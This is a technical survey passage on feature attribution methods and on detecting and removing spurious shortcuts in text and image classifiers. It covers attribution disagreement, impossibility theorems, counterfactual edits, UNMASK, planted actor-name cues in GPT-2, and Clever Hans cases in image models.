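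Attribution methods disagree on text partly because they choose different words in the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, applied six methods to a DistilBERT classifier for NLI. Plain gradients selected the noun in 1,951 two-word phrases such as "the ships", but in 899 of these, gradient × input selected the article. Gradient × input and two versions of integrated gradients also chose punctuation for about a tenth of their top four selections, even though nearly every sentence ends in a full stop. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find the right part of the sentence without finding the right word.

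One study measured agreement between attribution methods by phrase as well as by word, on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical choices. Average agreement was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random selections. But phrases are too coarse to reveal some shortcuts. If one method highlights "no" in "no dogs" and another highlights "dogs", they agree on the phrase, but only the first points to a reliance on negation words.

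The number of highlighted words also affects agreement. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, set this number for each sentence from its pattern of scores. This mainly helped gradient × input and integrated gradients, which had agreed least with other methods. The 2024 paper gives a reason for caution. Those two methods highlighted about seven words per text while most others highlighted about five, and longer lists overlap more easily. Integrated gradients (without the final multiplication by the input) agreed no better with other methods than with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Ignoring negative scores when setting the cut-off shortened the lists, and all six methods then did better than their shuffled copies.

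Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats eight methods, including LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients, as ways of fitting a simple model to the classifier. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit and in how they measure its error, and no method can fit best on every set of inputs. The different scores that occlusion and Shapley values gave "great" and "superb" are an example.

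This explanation covers only some cases. When two runs of LIME with too few samples rank words differently, both are estimating the same thing, so at least one ranking is wrong. And when a classifier demonstrably relies on a planted token, a method that ranks the token low has failed to find the shortcut, even if its scores correctly measure something else.

Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between attribution methods as indirect evidence of faithfulness, since a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods confirm it. They note that some methods resemble each other by design, but the reasoning holds only if the methods fail independently. Occlusion and gradients both give "great" and "superb" a score of 0, and a developer who took this as confirmation would overlook both words.

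### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions about a model can't be answered from its scores alone, however accurately one computes them. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity (if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would have by itself). Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns questions about how the output responds when one feature moves within some range around its real value, for example whether it responds at all. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside this range, and that the models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line behaviour outside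 it, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

Two models with one feature each show why the scores fail. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 0.8. Model A's output starts at 0, rises to 3 when the input reaches 0.5 and stays there. Model B's output also starts at 0, but rises to 4 at 0.5 and then falls, passing through 3 at 0.8. Completeness gives the feature a score of 3 − 0 = 3 in both models, even though a slightly larger input would leave A's output unchanged and lower B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

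They express the result in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem is about features with many possible values. If a word can only be present or absent, the feature has only two values, and the example above doesn't apply. But any position in a text can hold thousands of different words, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proof carries over to such cases. Suppose a classifier uses only the actor's name and gives "positive" a logit of 2 for "Eastwood", 2 for the mask token and −1 for "Streep". With the mask token as the baseline, "Eastwood" scores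 0, yet replacing it with "Streep" reverses the label. The score is correct as a comparison between "Eastwood" and the mask token, but it doesn't measure the effect of substituting another name.

Requiring a method to work on even the worst model is demanding, and trained networks may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. None of the experiments used text. Integrated gradients did well in the planted-shortcut tests on LSTMs, so its scores can still be useful for finding suspicious words, despite the theorem.

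Some approaches still work despite the theorem. All the usual methods are correct for linear models, and a plain gradient correctly describes very small changes. For larger changes, a developer can run the model on many altered inputs. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten pixels more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on an actor's name needs far fewer runs, because swapping in a few dozen other names is a good test.

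### Shortcuts that are not words

A classifier can also rely on a property of the whole text, such as its length. Suppose every word adds 0.01 to the logit for "positive", because enthusiastic reviewers wrote longer reviews in the training data, and "dull" also subtracts 1. A 300-word review that includes "dull" once has a logit of 3 − 1 = 2 and gets a positive label. Length contributed three times as much as "dull", but under occlusion "dull" scores −0.99 and every other word scores 0.01, so a display of these scores would highlight "dull" and only faintly mark the other 299 words.

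Replacing missing words with mask tokens can hide even this trace, because the text keeps its length. "Dull" then scores −1 and all other words score exactly 0. A developer might conclude that the classifier detected the criticism but handled it incorrectly for some unknown reason.

Word overlap is harder to spot because the highlights look sensible. An NLI classifier might predict entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Given the premise "The actor thanked the director" and the hypothesis "The director thanked the actor", it would wrongly predict entailment. Deleting "actor", "thanked" or "director" from the premise breaks the overlap, so all three words get high scores. A careful reader would use the same words, so the highlights don't reveal that the classifier ignored who thanked whom.

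Word scores can also mislead when a classifier relies on formatting. The score falls on whichever words are in capitals if the classifier relies on capital letters, and on no word if it relies on line breaks that the attribution method never removes. In these cases the scores may accurately reflect each word's effect, but the classifier's rule depends on a property that no single word has.

### What readers take from highlights

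Even faithful scores can mislead readers. Many tools display scores as coloured backgrounds, so a long word gets a larger coloured area than a short one with the same score. People also supply their own reasons for why a highlighted word matters. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes an experiment by Schuff and others that highlighted random words in reviews as if they predicted the sentiment. Participants invented explanations for them.

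Qu and colleagues studied words that really do predict sentiment, but the opposite sentiment from the one a reader would expect. In Amazon reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review because customers take a good fit for granted and mostly mention it when a part did not fit. "Problems" predicts a positive review because people write "without any problems". The researchers identified these words from the coefficients of logistic regression models, each trained on 200,000 reviews. The coefficients describe a classifier's general behaviour rather than a single prediction.

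In the study, 300 people judged which sentiment such words predicted. Those who saw only the word were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and only 25% of their answers both named the right sentiment and accepted the word as strong evidence. People who also saw how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews were right more often, but did not find these frequencies helpful or trustworthy. Adding example reviews or typical phrases to the frequencies worked best, although it did not make people more confident.

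A developer who saw "fit" at the top of a list might therefore report a shortcut or a bug where there was neither. A developer could also make the opposite error and accept a shortcut as valid evidence. Qu and colleagues counted it as correct to accept each word as evidence, because leaving that word out of the model significantly reduced performance. An actor's name that predicted positive reviews could pass the same test. Knowing why a word is predictive also does not show that the classifier uses it properly. For example, a classifier that always counts "fit" as negative will misjudge "a perfect fit".

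## Confirming a suspected shortcut and removing it

Because word scores depend on the method and its baseline, a high score for an actor's name only suggests that the classifier relies on the name. A counterfactual edit gives stronger evidence. The developer edits the review to remove the suspected cue without changing the correct label, then runs the classifier on both versions. For example, "A dull film, though Eastwood is in it" becomes "A dull film, though Hackman is in it". Both sentences are natural and negative, so a classifier that does the intended task should give them the same output. If the probability shifts consistently across many such pairs, the classifier relies on the name.

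An edit that tests for a shortcut has to leave the correct label unchanged, because a sound classifier should also change its prediction when "excellent" becomes "terrible". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, called a feature spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. Eisenstein later made the same distinction.

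### How UNMASK proposes and tests shortcuts

Swapping a name is easy, but removing the negation from a contradictory NLI pair while keeping the contradiction is harder. Someone also has to suggest which cues to test. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, automates both the editing and the suggestion of cues. It takes its candidates from a language model instead of from word scores, so it can also test properties of the whole text, such as length.

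In the first stage, GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one pattern checks whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, looked for errors in the code, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines. Ravuru and Srivastava then removed duplicates, which left 172 of the 625 patterns.

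The second stage measures the correlation between each pattern and each label with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among pairs with the pattern divided by the odds among all other pairs. A ratio of 1 means no correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava required a ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant correlation, first in 70% of the data and then in the remaining 30%. Of the patterns that passed both checks, they kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

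The third stage tests the classifier. A quick screening first checks pairs where the cue points to the wrong label, such as neutral pairs with a negation. If the classifier predicts the cue's label more often there than on pairs without the cue, the pattern goes on to the counterfactual edits:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern without changing the correct label.
2. The pattern's own line of code confirms that it is gone.
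3. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing what the label should be. If it disagrees, GPT-4o tries again.
4. The classifier runs on both versions, which gives Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

The edits confirm a pattern if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Confirmed on |
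|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| More than half the words shared | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | both |
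| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| Absolute words in both texts, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
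| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but it belongs to a rule that covers 21 negation words.)

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. The principle is right, but this row supports it only weakly. The pattern is so rare that the test had only 27 pairs, and by their calculation, a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. The average fall was also larger than for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT. RoBERTa provides better evidence, because its output hardly changed when the edits removed the pattern "there … no" from 78 pairs (p = 0.91).

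The confirmed effects may be overestimated. When a pair contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, so Δp is an upper limit for each. The three overlap patterns often occur together and may be a single shortcut. Some edits also changed the correct label. A person checked 50 of the NLI edits and found this in five, for example where "rarely" replaced "never". If BERT correctly abandoned the old label in a tenth of all pairs, that alone could lower the average by up to 10 points. The changes were mild, so their real contribution is probably much smaller, but the weakest effects in the table are under 7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava got the same verdicts in three training runs, but they used the same edits each time.

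### Why no sentiment word was confirmed

For the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB, the first two stages selected ten patterns each, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns were common enough to test on BERT. The edits confirmed none of them, and the probability fell by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Each dataset had only one training run.

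Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express the label itself. They also conclude that the classifier uses relevant evidence "rather than surface heuristics", but the test doesn't show that. BERT must be using sentiment words, since a review offers little other evidence. An edit that removes "superb" from an enthusiastic review has to leave the review positive, and the remaining praise can keep the probability high. Occlusion gave "great" and "superb" scores of zero for the same reason.

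The edits also used only reviews whose label matched the word. They therefore left out negative reviews containing "superb", which a rule that labels every review with that word positive would get wrong. All eight IMDB patterns had passed the screening, so BERT did favour the word's label on reviews with the opposite label. That may be because those reviews are mixed and hard to classify, but the edits do not show whether it is. Ratings such as "7/10", which changed RoBERTa's predictions in the MiCE experiments, were not among the ten IMDB patterns.

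### Retraining on balanced groups

UNMASK's last stage uses the confirmed rules to divide the training data. With three labels, each rule creates six groups, such as contradictions with a negation and contradictions without one. Taking the same number of examples from each group removes the link between negation and contradiction. The simplest repair, deep feature reweighting, then retrains only the classifier's last layer. Another repair, product of experts, trains the whole classifier together with a small model whose only input is the rules' results, so the classifier gains little from learning what the rules already predict.

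HANS is a set of NLI pairs in which the premise and hypothesis share many words, but half the pairs are not entailments. A weighted version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. It still misclassified most pairs in which the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, with accuracy rising only from 1.4% to 19.3%.

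On MNLI, retraining the last layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, from 62.1% to 37.9%. But in a separate measurement on BERT, the same method reduced the average response to the edits by 62%. A classifier can become less sensitive to a cue and still get worse at its task, so a repair needs testing for both sensitivity to the cue and task performance.

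On CivilComments the ranking of the methods reversed, and retraining the last layer worked best. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and others had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. Without those labels, UNMASK found words for six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female".

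The rule with the largest effect on CivilComments covers insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are real evidence of toxicity, just as "superb" is real evidence of praise. Editing the text can therefore confirm that a classifier depends on a cue, but someone still has to judge whether it should. Repairs can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With UNMASK's groups instead of groups based on single words, product of experts was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but less accurate on toxic ones.

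Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. In the safety section, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being preferred. In the mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In a section on staying focused, responses of over 300 words tended to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). They found no significant pattern among the 95 candidates in the precise instruction-following section. They tested no model here, so these are only correlations in the data, and refusing to give out personal information is often the right response. UNMASK can only find shortcuts that a line of code can detect, which rules out topic and style.

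### How rare a misleading name can be

Eshuijs and colleagues planted their shortcut, so they could vary its frequency. They detected actors' names in IMDB reviews, cut each review to two sentences and inserted one name into some positive reviews and another into some negative ones. They used four pairs of names, such as Morgan Freeman for positive and Adam Sandler for negative, and chose the actors arbitrarily. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on negative test reviews with the original name and after replacing it with the name planted in positive reviews, averaged over the four pairs.

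| Share of training reviews with the name | Approximate number | Accuracy, original name (%) | Accuracy, planted name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| 0.03% | 7 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| 0.3% | 75 | 69.9 | 33.4 |
| 1% | 249 | 76.8 | 3.6 |

At 0.1%, the effect depended on the name. Freeman and Cate Blanchett lowered accuracy by about 15 points, but Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks by less than one. The name did not have to be a perfect predictor either. When it appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time, at the same frequency, the average loss over both labels was still 4 points. The other experiments used 72 reviews per name. (The paper once gives this as 0.03% of the training set, but it is 0.3%.)

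### Finding the attention heads responsible

To find out where GPT-2 processed the name, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which copies part of one run of the network into another. They took 200 positive reviews containing the name that had been planted in negative reviews, and made a second version of each by replacing the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. After running both versions, they ran the first again but replaced one component's output with its output for the random name. If this substantially changed the difference between the label logits, that component had contributed to the name's effect. Path patching also let them choose which later components received the replacement, so they could separate direct from indirect effects.

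The direct effect came mainly from one attention head in the last layer and, to a lesser extent, from two in the layer before it. A second round of patching traced the information in these heads largely to the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that this layer retrieves what the network has learned about the name, and that the heads then move this information to the position where the label appears.

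They checked this by copying only these components' response to the planted name into runs with a random name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the planted name itself, so the components explain a little over half of the effect.

These findings led to Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), a method that scores tokens by what the attention heads take from them:

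score(i) = Σ A(i) · LD(x_i W_VO)

The sum is over the heads whose output pushes strongly towards either label. A(i) is the head's attention from the last token to token i, and x_i is the vector at token i before the head's layer. The matrix W_VO converts that vector into what the head would add at the last position, and LD is the resulting label-token logit difference. The score therefore includes the value vector's contribution, which attention weights don't include. Computing the score takes a single forward pass.

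Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, testing each review once with the planted name and once with a random one. HTA and LIME scored planted names above random ones about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores relative to their spread, so a cut-off is easier to choose from a few examples. LIME needed 1,000 or 3,000 runs per review (the paper gives both figures).

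The comparison is somewhat biased towards HTA, because its designers developed it on the same task and network. On reviews without planted names, HTA found as many sentiment words as LIME and, unlike LIME, gave a high score to the "10" in "4/10". But in later layers, the vector at a full stop may contain information about the whole sentence, and HTA would then attribute the sentence's influence to the full stop.

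Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point, so the heads evidently did little except process the planted names. Almost all of the remaining loss came from the positive name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, while the negative name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8. However, the heads that process a natural shortcut may also process legitimate evidence, and other heads sometimes compensate for those that researchers switch off.

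### Penalising word scores during training

Developers who already know which words to suspect can train the classifier to give them low scores. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, did this for identity words, which Dixon and colleagues had shown to cause false alarms in toxicity classifiers. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ (a_i − t_i)²

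Here a_i is the word's integrated-gradients score for "toxic", t_i is its target score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to identity words, whose target score is 0.

Without the penalty, a small convolutional network trained on Wikipedia comments gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. On template sentences, the summed differences in false alarms between identity words fell from 2.77 to 0.01, while accuracy on ordinary comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. Replacing every identity word with the same special token also equalised false alarms but lowered accuracy to 93.9%.

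The template test matters because a low score alone would not prove that the classifier had stopped using a word, as the example of "Eastwood" and "Streep" showed. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, although calculating the scores with fewer steps reduced this to six. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that someone has to supply the list of words and that the classifier now overlooks identity words used as insults.

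*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) penalises a different score, meant to measure a word's importance independently of its context. This suits the aim of stopping "Muslim" from raising the hate score by itself while the classifier still responds to what the comment says about Muslims. The penalty greatly reduced false alarms on news articles that mention such groups, and performance on the original kind of data stayed the same or improved. The test treats every news article as non-hateful, so it could not show whether the classifier began to miss real hate speech in news text.

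### Rewriting the training data

Kaushik and colleagues instead changed the data, without using a list of suspect words. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews to fit the opposite label, without unnecessary changes. Unlike UNMASK's edits, which remove a shortcut and keep the label, these rewrites leave possible shortcuts in place. Suppose "horror" appears in 70 negative and 30 positive reviews. If the workers keep the word, the rewrites add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing it, so it no longer predicts either label. In a linear classifier trained on the original and rewritten reviews, "horror" and "romantic" lost their influence.

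A bidirectional LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews was 79.3% accurate on original test reviews but only 55.7% on rewritten ones. After training on both versions, it reached 81.5% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. BERT's accuracy dropped less after training only on original reviews, from 87.4% on original test reviews to 82.2% on rewritten ones. Training BERT on the mixed data instead of an equal number of original reviews also improved its accuracy on other kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

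For NLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. After training on this data, a classifier given only the hypothesis reached 44.0% accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of original pairs. But the accuracy of BERT, given both sentences, also fell on ordinary pairs, from 77.8% to 73.5%.

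Later results were less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that models trained on rewritten pairs generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, suggest that this is because workers change only some of the legitimate evidence, and a classifier may fail to learn the rest. For example, if workers replace "brilliant" with "dull" but leave "I watched it twice", the unchanged phrase appears with both labels and looks uninformative. Joshi and He also found that rewritten data can strengthen existing spurious correlations, and recommend collecting more varied edits.

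### Correcting predictions without retraining

Hospitals may be unable to retrain a language model or collect rewritten patient records. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner correct individual predictions without retraining the model or knowing what the shortcut is. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. When they changed only the patient's stated gender, leaving the clinical evidence the same, the answer changed in 9.7% of cases for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

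The method reads the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" at an early layer, m_e, and at the last layer, m_l. It then adjusts the final difference m:

m′ = m + 2αe

The strength α was 0.5 in the main experiment. There are three cases:

- If the early and last layers favour different answers, e is 0 and nothing changes.
- If they agree and the preference has grown by more than 0.5, e is m_e, which reinforces it.
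- If they agree but the preference has not grown that much, e is −m_e when the early answer was "Yes" and 0 when it was "No".

For example, if the difference falls from 2 at the early layer to 1 at the end, the adjusted value is −1 and the answer becomes "No".

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct predictions. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected more errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Across all 16 diseases, the share of answers that changed with gender fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell more for hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%), but rose by about 3.5 points for hypertriglyceridemia and venous insufficiency.

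Nothing in the formula refers to gender, so the method could have been fixing unrelated mistakes. Sakib and colleagues therefore checked which errors disappeared when the gender changed. The method corrected 19.8% of those errors and 4.9% of the others. Pushing every wrong answer equally hard towards the right one corrected similar shares of the two groups, 13.7% and 14.8%, so the gender-dependent errors were not simply easier to fix. The model still relies on gender in many cases. All the tests used medical or biomedical text and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

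## Similar findings in images, question answering and internal features

Image classifiers, question-answering models and classifiers trained on a language model's internal vectors also learn shortcuts. For each of the main cases, the table lists the cue the model used, how researchers found it and what they changed to check that it mattered.

| Task | Cue | How researchers found it | What they changed |
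|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising horses | Source tag on the photograph | Heatmaps | Cut out the tag, or added one to a car |
| Telling huskies from wolves | Snow | They planted it | Nothing |
| Sorting small pictures into ten classes | Scattered pixels | Search for the fewest pixels that keep the prediction | Masked all other pixels |
| Recognising birds and cars | Background or a nearby object | They knew it beforehand | Replaced the cue, in the picture and inside the network |
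| Answering questions about pictures and tables | Generic words such as "how" | Integrated gradients | Added phrases made of such words |
| Telling professors from nurses | Gender | They planted it, then looked for it in internal features | Switched the features off |
| Detecting harmful requests | Phrasing and alarming words | Comparison with word counts | Rewrote the requests to be harmless |

### A source tag on horse photographs

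PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers that both did well on it. One was a deep neural network and the other an older design based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small image patches statistically. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's body language.)

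Layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps of a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but a source tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher-vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of horses. Editing pictures confirmed that the Fisher-vector classifier used the tag as a shortcut. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened that classifier's decision considerably and hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

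Looking at heatmaps one by one takes too long for a whole dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps automatically. For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures, this produced four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on portrait pictures, and tags on landscape pictures.

The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, because the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed this shortcut. Grouping by position would work less well for text, since an actor's name can appear anywhere in a review.

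### Snow behind the wolves

In their best-known image example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built in a shortcut. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of huskies and wolves, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The evidence that it relied on snow is the choice of training pictures and the pattern of predictions, because the researchers did not edit the snow out of any picture.

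They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME explanations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

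Some students may have changed their minds just because they had a second look. Their task was also easier than those in Adebayo and colleagues' image studies, because two predictions were visibly wrong and both mistakes involved the snow.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the counterpart of input reduction to pictures. For a picture x that a network assigns to class c, they looked for a minimal set of pixels S such that

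f_c(x with only S visible) ≥ τ

where f_c is the probability of the class and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, the sets averaged less than 5% of the picture.

Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every picture. Three types of network were slightly more confident about these reduced pictures than about the full ones. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced pictures were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows one network's accuracy under different conditions.

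| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2 |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.8 |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.1 |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0 |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3 |

Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that also hold for new pictures. Another possible explanation is that the selection itself reveals the first network's prediction to the second network, because the pixels were selected to support that prediction. Other networks trained on full pictures could not use this cue, and classified only 26% to 29% of the remnants correctly. The masking experiment is therefore good evidence that a few pixels are enough for a network to reach its prediction, but weaker evidence that the dataset contains a shortcut in those pixels. It also doesn't show that the network ignores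 the rest of a full picture.

Results on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, are easier to interpret. A network called Inception v3 needed only 9% of a picture's pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Those pixels clustered near the borders, although the main object is usually near the centre. For a picture of a pizza, they showed mostly the edge of the plate and the table.

Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient sets larger. For the network in the table, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%.

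### A cue that spreads through the network

In November 2026, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, reported that image classifiers keep using a cue after its removal. The removal in question happens inside the network. They made two versions of each picture, one with the cue and one without, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class. They then ran both versions. At one layer at a time, they replaced the vectors at the cue's position with those from the version without the cue, and let the network finish. Their measure is

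W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue)

Suppose an image of a bird in front of water gets a logit of 6 for "waterbird", and a neutral background reduces it to 4. If replacing the background's vectors at an early layer gives 4.1, W is 0.95, so the replacement removes nearly all of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 5.8, W is 0.1, because information about the water has by then spread to other positions, such as those of the bird.

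Wang and Lu tested a convolutional network and a transformer on the Waterbirds and UrbanCars datasets. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, W fell to a low level and stayed there for several layers. The low period typically began 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

The finding supports the earlier caution about attention weights in late layers, and the same caution applies to methods that change a late layer at a word's position. It does not undermine occlusion, which removes a word from the input and recalculates every layer. Wang and Lu used the same kind of removal to show that each cue mattered.

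On Waterbirds, removing the cue from test pictures raised accuracy on the worst group from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on pictures whose background matched the bird from 98.1% to 93.0%. Wang and Lu's method, which reconstructs the vectors at the cue's position before the cue's effect has spread too far, reached 93.8% and 97.2% on these groups, respectively. It needs a mask that marks the cue, so developers can use it only if they already know where the cue is.

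### Questions that a model hardly reads

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied integrated gradients to networks that answer questions about pictures, tables and paragraphs. The baseline was an empty question with the same picture, table or paragraph. For pictures, the highest-scoring words were mostly generic ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often scored near zero. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very". It also answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast they were speaking.

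To measure this, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except those that most often scored highest. With "color" as the only remaining word, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. It still kept 44.3% with an empty question, so much of the accuracy came from guessing a likely answer from the picture. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". On average, 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same.

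They also used high-scoring words to write phrases that should not change the answer, such as "in not a lot of words". Control phrases, such as "tell me", used low-scoring words. The table counts an answer as correct only if it stayed correct with every phrase in the group.

| Questions about | Original accuracy (%) | With high-scoring phrases (%) | With control phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 61.1 | 19.0 | 46.9 |
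| Tables | 33.5 | 3.3 | 27.1 |

The test on tables used four high-scoring phrases and only two controls, which exaggerates the gap. But accuracy on tables was also lower with any one of the high-scoring phrases (10.0% to 23.5%) than with any one of the controls (29.5% to 32.3%). The scores had therefore identified words that influenced the networks, although the high-scoring phrases were also longer and odder than most of the controls.

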